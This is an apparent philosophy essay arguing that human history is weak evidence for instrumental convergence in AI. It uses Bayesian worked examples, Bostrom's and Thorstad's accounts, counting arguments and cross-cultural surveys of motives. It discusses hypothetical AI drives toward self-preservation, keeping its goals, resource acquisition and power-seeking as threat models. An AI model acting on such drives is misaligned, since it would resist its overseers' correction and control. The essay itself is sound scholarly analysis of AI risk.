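# Why human history is a weak test of convergence for arbitrary AI goals

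## The historical argument and the thesis it is meant to support

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different ultimate aims will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, gathering resources and improving their technology. Philosophers and AI researchers care about it because, if it is true, people could predict a good deal about a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing what that AI wants. The usual case for the thesis is abstract reasoning about ends and means. Human history seems to offer evidence as well, and the inference from history, the historical argument, runs in four steps:

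1. Human societies have held very different values.
2. They have nevertheless sought the same means, above all better technology.
3. The attraction of those means therefore does not depend on the values.
4. An AI with any goal at all would therefore seek them too.

Examples are easy to find. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) quotes the Charter Oath of 1868, in which Japan's newly restored emperor announced that the country would seek knowledge throughout the world "so as to strengthen the foundations of imperial rule". The new government modelled its army on the French and its navy on the British, and in 1873 it replaced the samurai with conscripts. In *The Tasks of Business Executives*, Stalin (1931) told Soviet industrial managers that their country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up, since "those who fall behind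 get beaten". The Japanese government claimed its mandate from the gods and the Soviet government from the working class, but both set out to master the techniques of richer foreign powers.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes an argument close to the first three steps in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). He argues that modern science has had "a uniform effect on all societies that have experienced it", whatever their origins or culture, and gives two reasons. Technology brings decisive military advantages, so no state that values its independence can safely ignore it. Technology also makes possible an unlimited accumulation of wealth, which can satisfy an ever-expanding set of human desires. Fukuyama was explaining why human societies come to resemble one another, and he did not extend that explanation to machines. Each reason also depends on a condition. The first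 applies to states that value their independence and live among possible enemies, and the second applies to beings with human desires. Anyone who extends the argument to AI has to drop those conditions or show that an AI would meet them.

### Bostrom's two theses

An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help it achieve a final goal. The Chinese official Zhang Zhidong made much the same distinction in 1898 with the slogan "Chinese learning as substance, Western learning for application." He meant that China should adopt Western techniques, especially weapons, to protect a Confucian society.

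The standard statement of instrumental convergence is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends it alongside the orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a very intelligent agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi, or making paperclips. In the historical argument, "arbitrary goals" are final goals drawn from this whole range, with no presumption that they resemble human ones.

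If goals can vary that freely, prediction looks hopeless, and the instrumental convergence thesis is Bostrom's answer to that worry. Some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Building on two papers that Stephen Omohundro wrote in 2008, Bostrom names five:

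- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists in the future can still act for its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping its final goals as they are: an agent will do more for its present goal later on if it still has that goal.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and better information lead to better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better technology gets more of what the agent values out of the same inputs.
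- Resource acquisition: matter, energy and computing power are useful for most projects.

People fit some items on the list better than others. Bostrom notes that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift. His example is someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child in a way they do not yet. The historical argument draws mainly on technology, resources and security, where the human record seems to support the thesis better.

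The historical argument relies mostly on technology, and Bostrom heavily qualifies the claim that technology is a convergent goal. An agent has to weigh the gain from a new technology against what it takes to obtain it, learn to use it and fit it to what the agent already has. The answer can also differ between agents. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the Luddite handloom weavers expected the looms to make their skills obsolete, and Bostrom grants that the weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them. Technological perfection is therefore a convergent goal only in a special sense, in which a technology is considered in a particular social setting and its advantages and drawbacks are judged by the final values of a specified agent. This already weakens the inference that the attraction of technology does not depend on values, because whether a society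 wants looms depends at least partly on which of its members decide and what they want.

Bostrom's clearest case is a superintelligent "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals that can set policy for the whole world. Such an agent would have reason to perfect whatever technologies let it shape the world as it prefers, probably including self-replicating spacecraft. But Bostrom lists reasons why even a singleton might not develop a particular technology. It might foresee no use for the technology or judge that developing it would take too many resources. It might have a final value that forbids the technology, or have committed itself earlier not to develop it. It might also worry about what rebels could do with the technology if its rule broke down. And some present-day reasons for developing technology, such as arms races, would not apply to a singleton.

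Meiji Japan and the Soviet Union both had dangerous rivals, and a singleton would not face the kind of pressure that Stalin described. Where agents do compete with others of similar power, Bostrom says that strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". So the historical examples come from the conditions in which the theory is least settled, and there are no historical examples of a singleton, which is the theory's best case.

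Bostrom does not derive the thesis from human behaviour, and his remarks about people give the historical argument little support. He suggests that human minds form a "small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different only because people judge differences between minds on a scale calibrated on humans. Even an intelligent alien would probably be less foreign than an AI could be. Evolution would have shaped the alien too, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators and offspring, and perhaps, if it came from a social species, about loyalty to its group and its own reputation. An AI need not care about any of these for their own sake. Compared with the range of goals that possible minds could have, the Meiji emperor's aims and Stalin's differ little.

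Bostrom's account of why people accumulate wealth supports the same conclusion. People usually seek far more than they need to survive, partly for comfort but in large part to gain "status, mates, friends and influence". Bostrom warns against concluding that an AI without a social life would seek few resources. With mature technology, an agent could use basic resources for almost any purpose, and collecting them would keep getting easier. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might still use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them. Whether or not this argument is persuasive, it gives a different reason for accumulation from the human one. On Bostrom's own account, then, people and an AI might behave alike for different reasons, so human behaviour is poor evidence about the AI's reasons.

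### Usefulness and pursuit

Bostrom's formulation joins two claims with the word "implying". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates them into Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization, or the usefulness claim, is that a means, such as better technology, would help to achieve a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit, or the pursuit claim, is that agents with a wide range of final goals will in fact pursue that means.

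The pursuit claim is harder to establish, because agents usually have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would serve many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The degree of pursuit matters too. Most people want a salary, few would commit robbery for more, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks people refrain from seeking such control not only because they would probably fail, but also because most of them find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing. Arguments for AI catastrophe depend on agents pursuing power to that extreme degree, and he holds that neither the existing informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems show that they would.

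In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalises the idea of power and finds a similar gap. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal contains at least some truth but may predict little, because we cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which fits Bostrom's choice of the singleton as the clearest case.

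The usefulness claim hardly needs historical evidence, since a better rifle is as useful to a monarchist as to a communist. History appears to add evidence that societies actually pursue useful things. Japan and the Soviet Union stood to gain from foreign technology, and they made great sacrifices to acquire it. But the bank example shows that whether an agent pursues a useful thing depends on everything else the agent cares about, and much of that may be the same across human societies.

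### The shared-drives objection

The shared-drives objection is that human societies converged because people everywhere have the same evolved drives, such as fear of injury or desire for status. These drives could push a monarchy and a workers' state towards the same arsenal, with little influence from either creed. Technology's appeal would then be independent of the creeds but would still depend on drives that all the societies shared and that an AI may lack. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reports a version of the objection in which humans may seek power because of a specific evolutionary history that often selected for power-seeking directly, and AI systems will not share that history. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a living thing has to keep itself going or die, whereas a language model, the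 kind of system behind current chatbots, takes its goals from its users' prompts and has no intrinsic motivation to preserve itself, dominate others or compete for resources.

The objection is only to an inference from history, and instrumental convergence could be true even if that inference is worthless. Carlsmith points out that some versions of the objection neglect the main argument, which is that power is useful for pursuing objectives, not that AIs will seek power because humans do. A companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, illustrates this with a robot that has to cross a street to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't need to fear death to avoid trucks, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is wrecked. If that reasoning is good, it supports convergence without the examples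 of Japan or the Soviet Union, but it doesn't repair the historical argument. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* contains the complaint that instrumental convergence "over-analogizes" AI with evolved organisms. That complaint doesn't seem to apply to Bostrom's thesis, which doesn't rest on such an analogy, but it does apply to the historical argument.

There are at least three candidate explanations of human convergence, with different implications for AI. One is reasoning from different goals: each society worked out that technology would serve its own values. If that is the whole story, the inference to arbitrary goals looks fairly good, since an AI able to plan could do the same reasoning. A second explanation is shared drives, and then the inference fails for any AI without them. (Some AIs might have something similar. Heylighen thinks that language models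 implicitly absorb human values from the text they learn from. But an AI that resembles people for this reason is no example of an AI with arbitrary goals.)

The remaining explanation is rivalry or copying between societies. Haym and Motin quote the political scientist Barry Posen, who says that states copy successful practices and that "those who fail to imitate are unlikely to survive." Societies could converge because governments see the danger and reform, or because unreformed states disappear, leaving only survivors that look modern. Either way, the lesson would apply to AIs that face similar competition, but not obviously to an AI without rivals.

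Even when states are rivals, their preferences may still affect what they do. Haym and Motin work within neorealism, a school of international relations that explains states' behaviour by the distribution of power among them. They say that one of the school's core assumptions is that states share the same preferences, and that its predictions would become indeterminate if preferences could vary. A theory that assumes uniform preferences cannot show that preferences make no difference. Rivalry also did not affect all states equally. By 1860 both China and Japan had reason to see the Western powers as a threat. Japan's rulers had only loose control over some 260 semi-autonomous domains, but the country remade its state within a few decades and defeated Russia in 1905. China began with more people, more wealth and a far more centralised administration, but reformed half-heartedly. Haym and Motin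 attribute the difference to China's long dominance in Asia, which had left its rulers and officials confident in their old methods.

The three explanations can all be true of the same case. Stalin argued from rivalry when he told the managers that foreign powers from the Mongols to the Japanese had beaten old Russia because it was backward. He then reasoned from a communist final goal, saying that the Soviet Union had a still higher obligation to the workers of the world and that industrial success would bring them over to the revolution. He also appealed to shame, which people of any creed would understand, by saying that the country had to justify those workers' hopes or "utterly disgrace" itself. We cannot tell from the speech which of these motives would have been enough alone, and its weight as evidence about AI depends on how likely the same push for industry would have been without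 the human motives.

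## Why a shared cause weakens the inference

How much a piece of evidence is worth depends on how well it separates rival explanations. Suppose that nine in ten people with flu cough, that nine in ten people with a cold cough, and that one in ten healthy people do. A cough is then good evidence that someone is ill and no evidence at all about which illness they have. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. For a cough, the ratio of flu to good health is 9 and the ratio of flu to a cold is 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, uses the ratio directly:

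odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however striking the observation. Human convergence on technology is a lot like the cough.

### A worked example

Take three hypotheses about why human societies with different creeds have all sought better technology:

- **General pursuit (A).** Better technology would help to achieve most final goals, and agents with most final goals pursue it.
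- **Shared drives (B).** Better technology would help to achieve most final goals, but that is not enough to make most agents pursue it. Humans pursue it because of their evolved drives.
- **Narrow use (C).** Better technology would help to achieve only a few final goals.

The general pursuit hypothesis includes both the usefulness claim and the pursuit claim, the shared drives hypothesis includes only the usefulness claim, and the narrow use hypothesis includes neither. We assign each hypothesis a probability of one third before looking at history.

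Then ask how probable human convergence would be on each hypothesis. If general pursuit is true, convergence is nearly certain, say 0.95. If shared drives is true, it is still very likely, because people who fear attack and want comfort and status will usually want better weapons and better tools, whatever their priests or party secretaries tell them. Call that 0.90. If technology helps with only a few goals, human goals would probably not be among them, so say 0.10. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure, and rescaling so that the results add up to 100%, gives the last column:

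| Hypothesis | Before looking at history | Probability of human convergence | After looking at history |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pursuit (A) | 33% | 0.95 | 49% |
| Shared drives (B) | 33% | 0.90 | 46% |
| Narrow use (C) | 33% | 0.10 | 5% |

The historical record nearly rules out narrow use, because it is 9.5 times as likely under general pursuit. But it is only about 1.06 times as likely under general pursuit as under shared drives (0.95 / 0.90), so the odds between those two barely change. The probability of general pursuit rises from 33% to 49% only because narrow use becomes less probable, and the probability of shared drives rises nearly as much for the same reason.

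Nobody has measured these inputs. They only illustrate how the inference works, and some of the results depend heavily on them. The 0.10, for instance, assumes that human goals would be unlikely to fall among the few that technology serves. Someone who thinks evolved creatures are the sort of agent that benefits from tools might put it at 0.5, and narrow use would then keep 21%.

### Why more societies do not help

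The calculation treated human convergence as one observation, but history contains many societies that could be counted separately. If twenty of them were independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, together they would multiply the odds of general pursuit over shared drives by about 3 (1.0556 to the power of 20 is 2.95), raising the probability of general pursuit to about 75%.

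Whether the societies are independent tests depends on what the 10% chance of non-convergence under shared drives represents. It might be the chance that human drives do not, on balance, push people towards technology at all. Whether they do is a fact about the species, so one society is enough to settle it. If the drives pushed the Japanese towards foreign technology, they would also push the Russians and the other eighteen societies, so those cases add no evidence. If the 5% chance of non-convergence under general pursuit is also a single uncertainty about all the cases, the probability of twenty convergences is still 0.95 under general pursuit and 0.90 under shared drives, and the ratio stays at 1.06.

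Alternatively, the missing 10% might cover local accidents, such as an unusually stubborn court, that strike each society separately. The twenty cases would then count separately, but the conclusion would rest entirely on a gap of five percentage points between two guesses. If both figures are 0.90, twenty cases leave the odds exactly where they were. If the figures are the other way round, twenty cases favour shared drives by about 3 to 1. Repetition magnifies whatever error went into the guesses. (Societies also copy one another, which reduces the number of separate cases further.)

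The inference is confounded because a factor other than the one under study was present in every case and could have produced the pattern. Meiji Japan and the Soviet Union had different creeds, yet both pushed for technology. Comparing them is a fair test of whether a particular creed is necessary. But people in both countries could see that technology was useful, and they also had human drives. Since both factors were always present, we cannot tell from the comparison whether either would have been enough without the other.

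A defender of the historical argument might answer that evidence from very different societies should count for more than evidence from similar ones. This is an instance of what philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which says that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled repeated tests with instruments that are not fully reliable and found surprising results that cast doubt on the thesis. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replied that their model treats unreliable sources as giving random answers, and that the thesis holds if those sources are systematically biased instead. Bias is the better analogy here, since shared drives would push every society in the same direction. But Claveau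 also found that when sources can be partly independent, greater independence does not always strengthen confirmation, and Claveau and Grenier (2017), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that the thesis fails in still more circumstances.

For history, the kind of variety in the evidence matters. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* proposes that new evidence is diverse in the relevant way if it discriminates between the favoured hypothesis and a rival that earlier evidence has not ruled out. The variety of human creeds meets this standard to some extent. If only communist states had industrialised, communism would be a serious candidate for the cause, and Japan's industrialisation helps to rule that out. But adding a Confucian society, a Catholic one and a liberal one only rules out more rivals of the same kind, on which a particular creed is the cause. None of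 these cases rules out the hypothesis that shared human drives are the cause.

### What a better test would look like

A doctor who wants to tell flu from a cold might take the patient's temperature. The equivalent here is to look at a society in which the drives are weak. Suppose a community whose members have largely given up wealth and status and have little fear of death (some religious orders are candidates) still seeks better technology. The probability of this is fairly high under general pursuit, say 0.8, but lower under shared drives, say 0.3, and under narrow use, say 0.1. Starting from the percentages in the table, this observation raises general pursuit to about 73% and lowers shared drives to 26% and narrow use to 1%. The likelihood ratio of general pursuit to shared drives is 2.7, so this single case shifts the odds between them nearly as much as twenty independent ordinary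 cases would.

The test could also count against general pursuit. If the community showed no interest in better technology, the relevant probabilities would be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and the probability of general pursuit would fall from 49% to 21%.

The result is very sensitive to the 0.3, which reflects how thoroughly the community has escaped the drives. Monks still get hungry, and an abbot may care about his abbey's reputation. If these remaining drives raise the figure to 0.6, the final probability of general pursuit is 58% instead of 73%. At 0.8, the same figure as for general pursuit, the case provides no evidence either way, and the probability is 51%. At 0.1, it would be 88%. The value of any real example therefore depends mostly on how far its members' motives differ from everyone else's, and much less on how unusual their beliefs are.

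A defender of the historical argument could also challenge the 0.90 figure for ordinary societies, which seems to me the most promising objection.

Human drives do not obviously lead to technology. People can win status with poetry, ritual or cattle, and they can respond to a threat by paying tribute. If the drives alone would produce convergence only half the time, ordinary history brings the probability of general pursuit to 61% and that of shared drives to 32%. The strength of the shared-drives objection therefore depends partly on how strongly human motives push towards technology by themselves.

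### Explaining the sample and going beyond it

Two hypotheses can fit the same observations equally well and still differ on cases that have not been observed. The formulas *y = x* and *y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)* give identical values when *x* is 0, 1 or 2, but when *x* is 10, the first gives 10 and the second gives 730. Repeating the measurements at 0, 1 and 2 cannot show which formula is right.

The same is true of the two hypotheses here, general pursuit and shared drives. On the figures in the table, the chance that one more ordinary human society would seek better technology is 88%, and this barely depends on which hypothesis is true. For an agent whose drives are as weak as those of the imagined community, the chance is 53%. History therefore supports a confident prediction about the next human society, but a much less confident one about a different kind of agent.

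Predictions about strangers work for the same reason. *Mind design space*, an article on the Alignment Forum, lists things one can safely assume about a random human: standard emotions such as anger and sadness, standard senses, and a language. These come from adaptation to the environment humans evolved in. Someone who has met only a few hundred people can make good guesses about billions more because they all belong to the same species. Those guesses would be just as good even if no other possible mind had any of these features.

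### Humans as a dot in the space of minds

Yudkowsky has a well-known picture of how far we must extrapolate to get from humans to AI. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes a 2008 version in which a tiny circle on a huge map of possible minds contains all humans, a slightly larger one contains all biological life, and the rest is "the space of minds-in-general". Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* shrinks humanity to a single dot, because all people have the same cerebral cortex, cerebellum and thalamus. "Artificial intelligence" covers everything outside the dot, so the answer to most questions about what AIs want depends on the AI, though people tend to ask them as if AIs were a foreign tribe with its own customs.

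The Arbital page also argues from numbers. If designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. A claim about every possible mind then has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has some property has as many chances to be true. This is a useful warning against claims about all minds, but like counting twenty societies as twenty tests, it treats cases as separate when one reason may cover them all. Every even number is divisible by two for the same reason, so that claim isn't less likely to be true because there are infinitely many of them. Similarly, if there is a reason why nearly any agent with a goal would want better technology, the number of possible designs doesn't make that less likely.

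Arbital also allows for claims about what most minds would be like, and these are the claims at issue. Bostrom's formal statement of the convergence thesis refers to "a wide range" of final goals, but he introduces it by saying that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. In the discussion under AI researcher Richard Ngo's post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, one participant objects that it is a huge leap from "a wide range" to "the vast majority". For example, a wide range of animals can fly, but most animals may not be able to.

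### What "most possible minds" means

To say that most minds have some property, we need a measure, which is a rule for assigning sizes or probabilities to regions of the space of possible minds. Counting doesn't work if the space is infinite, and *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) argues that it is, assuming minds are software. Infinite collections have no natural proportions, because the apparent proportion depends on the order in which the members are listed. For example, half of the whole numbers seem to be even in the usual order, but only a third seem to be if we list two odd numbers before each even one.

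Gallow shows that the problem affects goals directly. Gallow represents an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number to each way the world could be, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy the agent better. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many of these functions favour each act. So we can't say which act is likelier without a probability distribution over the possible desires.

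Gallow's distribution meets three conditions. The agent's expected satisfaction is the same in every world, its actual satisfaction is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and learning how much the agent likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes others. These conditions avoid favouring any particular goal, but the last one excludes reasonable inferences, such as that an agent delighted with a thousand paperclips would probably also be pleased with a thousand and one. Gallow assumes that desires are sampled at random only for the sake of argument, and considers it a fair worry that an AI trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task than to have some other desire.

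*Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to show why no distribution is the obvious one. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Choosing the chord's two end points at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at a right angle to the radius gives 1/2. Choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. Each method is uniform over a different set of possibilities, and "at random" does not specify which method to use. The AI researcher Nora Belrose raises the same objection about minds in an online comment, asking how anyone has established a measure on the space "that isn't totally arbitrary".

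A commenter on the Bertrand essay argues that the method of picking a random mind hardly matters. Whether one picks computer programs that encode a goal, with shorter programs likelier, or random parameters for a vast neural network, minds that value human happiness would be a tiny share on almost any such method unless someone had built that preference into it. The essay's author replies that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain, yet natural selection produces legs again and again. The commenter is probably right that human-like motives are rare on most measures, but the example shows that a trait's rarity is a poor guide to whether a selection process will produce it.

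### Real AIs are not random draws

People build AIs for purposes, using particular methods and data. *Seq Rerun The Design Space of Minds in General*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's picture, includes a comment about AIs that torture simulated people. According to the comment, their likelihood has almost nothing to do with their share of the space of possible minds, because someone would have to choose such an AI deliberately or make a small error while aiming for a friendly one.

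*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay that Belrose wrote with Quintin Pope, gives a numerical example. In an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are about 10^430,096,561 ways to answer all the possible problems while getting those 992 right. The share that also gets more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Counting would predict that the network would fail on new problems, but it succeeded. Belrose and Pope were arguing about whether AIs will deceive their makers. Success at addition reveals little about which goals training produces, but it does show that the number of possible outcomes of one kind can be a very poor guide to what training will produce.

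Thorstad applies a similar objection to values. He would help an old lady across the street, not rob her. If we added blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of shuffling his values among them would favour a crime. That does not make him any more likely to have become a criminal, because his upbringing and capacity to learn did not shuffle his values at random.

Reasoning about the whole space still has some value. Another participant in the discussion under Ngo's post points out that we can be confident that the most distant Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way does not have a map like Earth's, even though planets are not random draws from the space of possible maps. The analogy works well for very specific patterns, such as the human bundle of drives. An AI would be unlikely to have the whole bundle without some process directed at it, though training on human text might be such a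 process. Seeking better technology is a much less specific pattern, and the analogy gives no reason to expect it or to rule it out.

The dispute over measures weakens the historical argument more than it weakens the shared-drives objection. The historical argument ends with a claim about an AI with any goal, and even the weaker claim about most goals needs a measure. The claim of general pursuit in the worked example also needs one, unless it is recast as a claim about the AIs that people are likely to build. The objection requires only that human societies have similar basic drives and that an AI could lack them. Both could be true whatever fraction of the space of minds humans occupy.

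### Weak evidence and contrary evidence

Suppose someone starts with even odds between general pursuit and shared drives, then takes human history to favour general pursuit by 10 to 1. Their confidence in general pursuit rises to 91%. If they then notice the shared drives and cut the ratio to 1.06, their confidence falls to 51%. This drop only removes an unjustified increase and returns them almost to where they started, though its size may make it feel like the discovery of strong evidence against convergence.

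A person's starting odds depend on other arguments. Someone convinced by the coffee-fetching robot might start with odds of 9 to 1 for general pursuit over shared drives, while someone who found Thorstad's bank example more convincing might start at 1 to 9. Both should have about the same odds after considering human history as they did before. Evidence against general pursuit would have to be more probable under shared drives than under general pursuit, such as the imagined community showing no interest in better technology.

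People on both sides of debates about AI can mistake the refutation of an argument for proof of the opposite. One commenter on Ngo's post complains of "too big a jump" from the claim that other people are wrong to the claim that the arguments for AI risk are right. Early writers on AI risk had refuted the view that a smart AI would automatically be good, but this showed only that a bad outcome was possible. A sceptic who moves from "human history is poor evidence for convergence" to "AIs will not seek power" makes the same mistake in the other direction.

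Ordinary human societies would look much the same under either hypothesis, so we should expect to be unable to tell the two apart by studying them, whichever is true. That inability is therefore not evidence against general pursuit. A failed search would make general pursuit less likely if the hypothesis implied that history would contain some distinctive pattern, and historians had looked for that pattern without finding it.

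## Surveys and experiments on the motives that human societies share

The shared-drives objection depends on people everywhere having much the same basic motives. If they don't, Japan and the Soviet Union look more like tests of different goals. The evidence comes from genetics, questionnaires and experiments, and it is better for some motives than for others.

### The genetic argument

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* that evolution could hardly have given people very different minds. A complex adaptation needs many genes working together. Natural selection assembles it gene by gene, and a gene that helps only alongside another gives little advantage until the other is common. If an adaptation needs six genes, and each is present in a random tenth of the population, only one individual in a million would have all six (0.1⁶), so the genes would almost never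 help and would not spread. Because of sexual reproduction, that individual would also pass on only about half the set to each child. By the time an adaptation is complex, nearly every member of the species must have some version of it.

The argument allows small differences. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. The argument also allows complex differences between the sexes where selection pushes them in opposite directions, because neither sex can drive the other to extinction. Yudkowsky cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes telling stories, making promises and becoming sexually jealous, things anthropologists rarely bother to report about a newly discovered tribe.

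One commenter on the essay pointed out that a gene can spread even if only 20% of the population has the gene it depends on, as long as it does no harm by itself. Selection in its favour is then five times weaker, but may still be enough. Selection can also preserve variety when a trait is an advantage only while it is rare, and another commenter suspects that several human personality types are of this kind. The environment can also make similar organisms develop differently. These objections make it risky to assume that everyone feels fear equally strongly, though they hardly weaken the idea that almost everyone can feel it.

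In another exchange under the essay, a reader asked whether the rule also covers ideas. The answer was that it doesn't, because people can change many parts of an idea or an artefact at once. A revolutionary party can replace a constitution in a week, but not its citizens' fear of injury. On the genetic argument, we should therefore expect very different creeds combined with very similar drives. But we can't tell from this argument which motives are complex adaptations, only that if the desire for status is one, nearly everyone has it.

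### Seven motives in 42 countries

Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) provide the broadest direct evidence in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*. They start from seven motives that evolutionary reasoning leads them to expect in all humans. Participants rated 66 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement about status was "It's important to me that others respect my rank or position."

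The first wave covered 8,998 people in 32 countries between 2016 and 2019. The second covered 6,917 people in 29 countries in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Nineteen countries took part in both. The table gives first-wave results. Where the researchers split a motive into several scales, the table uses the scale closest to the general motive.

| Motive | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest national average | Highest national average |
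|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | 4.59 | 1.24 | Germany, 3.59 | Uganda, 5.52 |
| Disease avoidance | 4.02 | 1.22 | Germany, 3.19 | Senegal, 5.05 |
| Affiliation with groups | 4.98 | 1.04 | Japan, 4.46 | Italy and Senegal, 5.53 |
| Status | 4.60 | 1.16 | Spain, 3.76 | Senegal, 5.81 |
| Mate seeking | 3.41 | 1.46 | Czech Republic, 2.83 | Japan, 4.18 |
| Mate retention | 5.69 | 1.06 | Japan, 5.10 | Spain, 6.25 |
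| Care for family | 5.66 | 1.19 | Hong Kong, 5.13 | Senegal, 6.39 |

An honest respondent with no interest in status or safety would score near 1 on those scales, and no country's average was close to that. Japan and Russia scored almost the same on self-protection (4.55 and 4.52), though Russia scored higher on status (4.65 against 4.06). An average of 4.60 for status is only slightly above the neutral point of 4, so the motive is widespread, but respondents did not describe it as dominant. Some may have been reluctant to admit to it.

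Most of the variation in status scores was between people in the same country. If all 32 countries count equally, these differences account for about 85% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread), and differences between national averages account for the other 15%. The countries at the extremes are still far apart. If scores follow a bell curve, a random participant from Senegal would outscore a random participant from Spain on status about nine times in ten.

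Pick and colleagues also grouped countries by their whole pattern of motives. The groups did not follow the usual divisions between Western and non-Western countries or between rich and poor ones. In the first wave, the United States was grouped with several Latin American countries, and Senegal and Uganda with Italy, Spain, Thailand and China. This is roughly what one would expect if creeds and institutions have little influence on basic motives. The second wave fits this less well, because all the post-communist countries were in one subgroup, along with Colombia and Lebanon. A shared political past may have had some influence on motives, or these countries may have had something else in common.

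During the pandemic, average disease avoidance rose from 4.05 to 5.13 in the United States and from 4.07 to 5.15 in Turkey, but only from 3.50 to 3.64 in the Czech Republic. The two survey waves used separate samples, so the virus may not explain all of the change. Still, the pattern suggests that most people have this motive and that danger can strengthen it. A foreign military threat could similarly strengthen the desire for security in both a monarchy and a workers' state, in which case rivalry and shared drives would be parts of the same explanation.

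These numbers have several limitations. The researchers used convenience samples, including university students and paid online workers, and the average age in the first wave was 24. The questionnaire covers only the motives that its designers had in mind, so it could not reveal a society with a very different dominant motive. The participants also lived long after most of the convergence that the historical argument is about, and they grew up with modern schools, markets and media, which may have made their motives more alike. The genetic argument helps with this last problem, since it applies to Meiji samurai as much as to present-day students, but it gives no information about averages.

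### Values within and between countries

Values are the broad aims that people say should guide their lives, and they differ from motives such as fear. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed one of the standard ways of measuring values. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), he distinguished ten types of value by the goals behind them and tested the scheme on 97 samples from 44 countries.

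Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked how far countries differ in the importance they give to such values. They used three sets of data, each with its own way of measuring values:

- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with 42,359 people in 19 European countries
- the World Value Survey, with 84,887 people in 62 countries

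The two larger sets used representative national samples, so one of the main worries about the study of motives doesn't apply to them. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong. They also ruled out two possible artefacts. People might judge themselves against their compatriots, which would hide real national differences, or people in different countries might use rating scales differently.

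The values that everyone rated highly were those associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence, which roughly mean running one's own life, having close ties to others and being good at things. These are not quite the motives that the shared-drives objection usually names, such as fear and the pursuit of status. A wish to be competent might lead people towards better tools, but it is very different from fear of conquest. So the study supports the general claim that human societies have similar priorities more than the specific claim that fear and the pursuit of status are the motives they share. Conformity was the exception, as the only kind of value that seemed a good candidate for being shared within a culture but not across cultures.

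In *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture*, Ng, Woo and colleagues (2016) measured how much difference culture makes to people's values by dividing 144,857 workers into 31 major language groups. Language group explained between 7% and 17% of the variance in each value. There is no agreed threshold at which values count as determined by culture, so they compared values with personality traits, which culture arguably does not determine. Language group explained 3% to 12% of the variance in personality traits, which was not significantly different, statistically, from the result for values.

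Even 17% is a modest amount. At that level, the typical gap between two workers from different language groups is only about 10% larger than the gap between two workers from the same group. At 7%, it is about 4% larger. (The ratio of the gaps is 1/√(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of variance that the group explains.)

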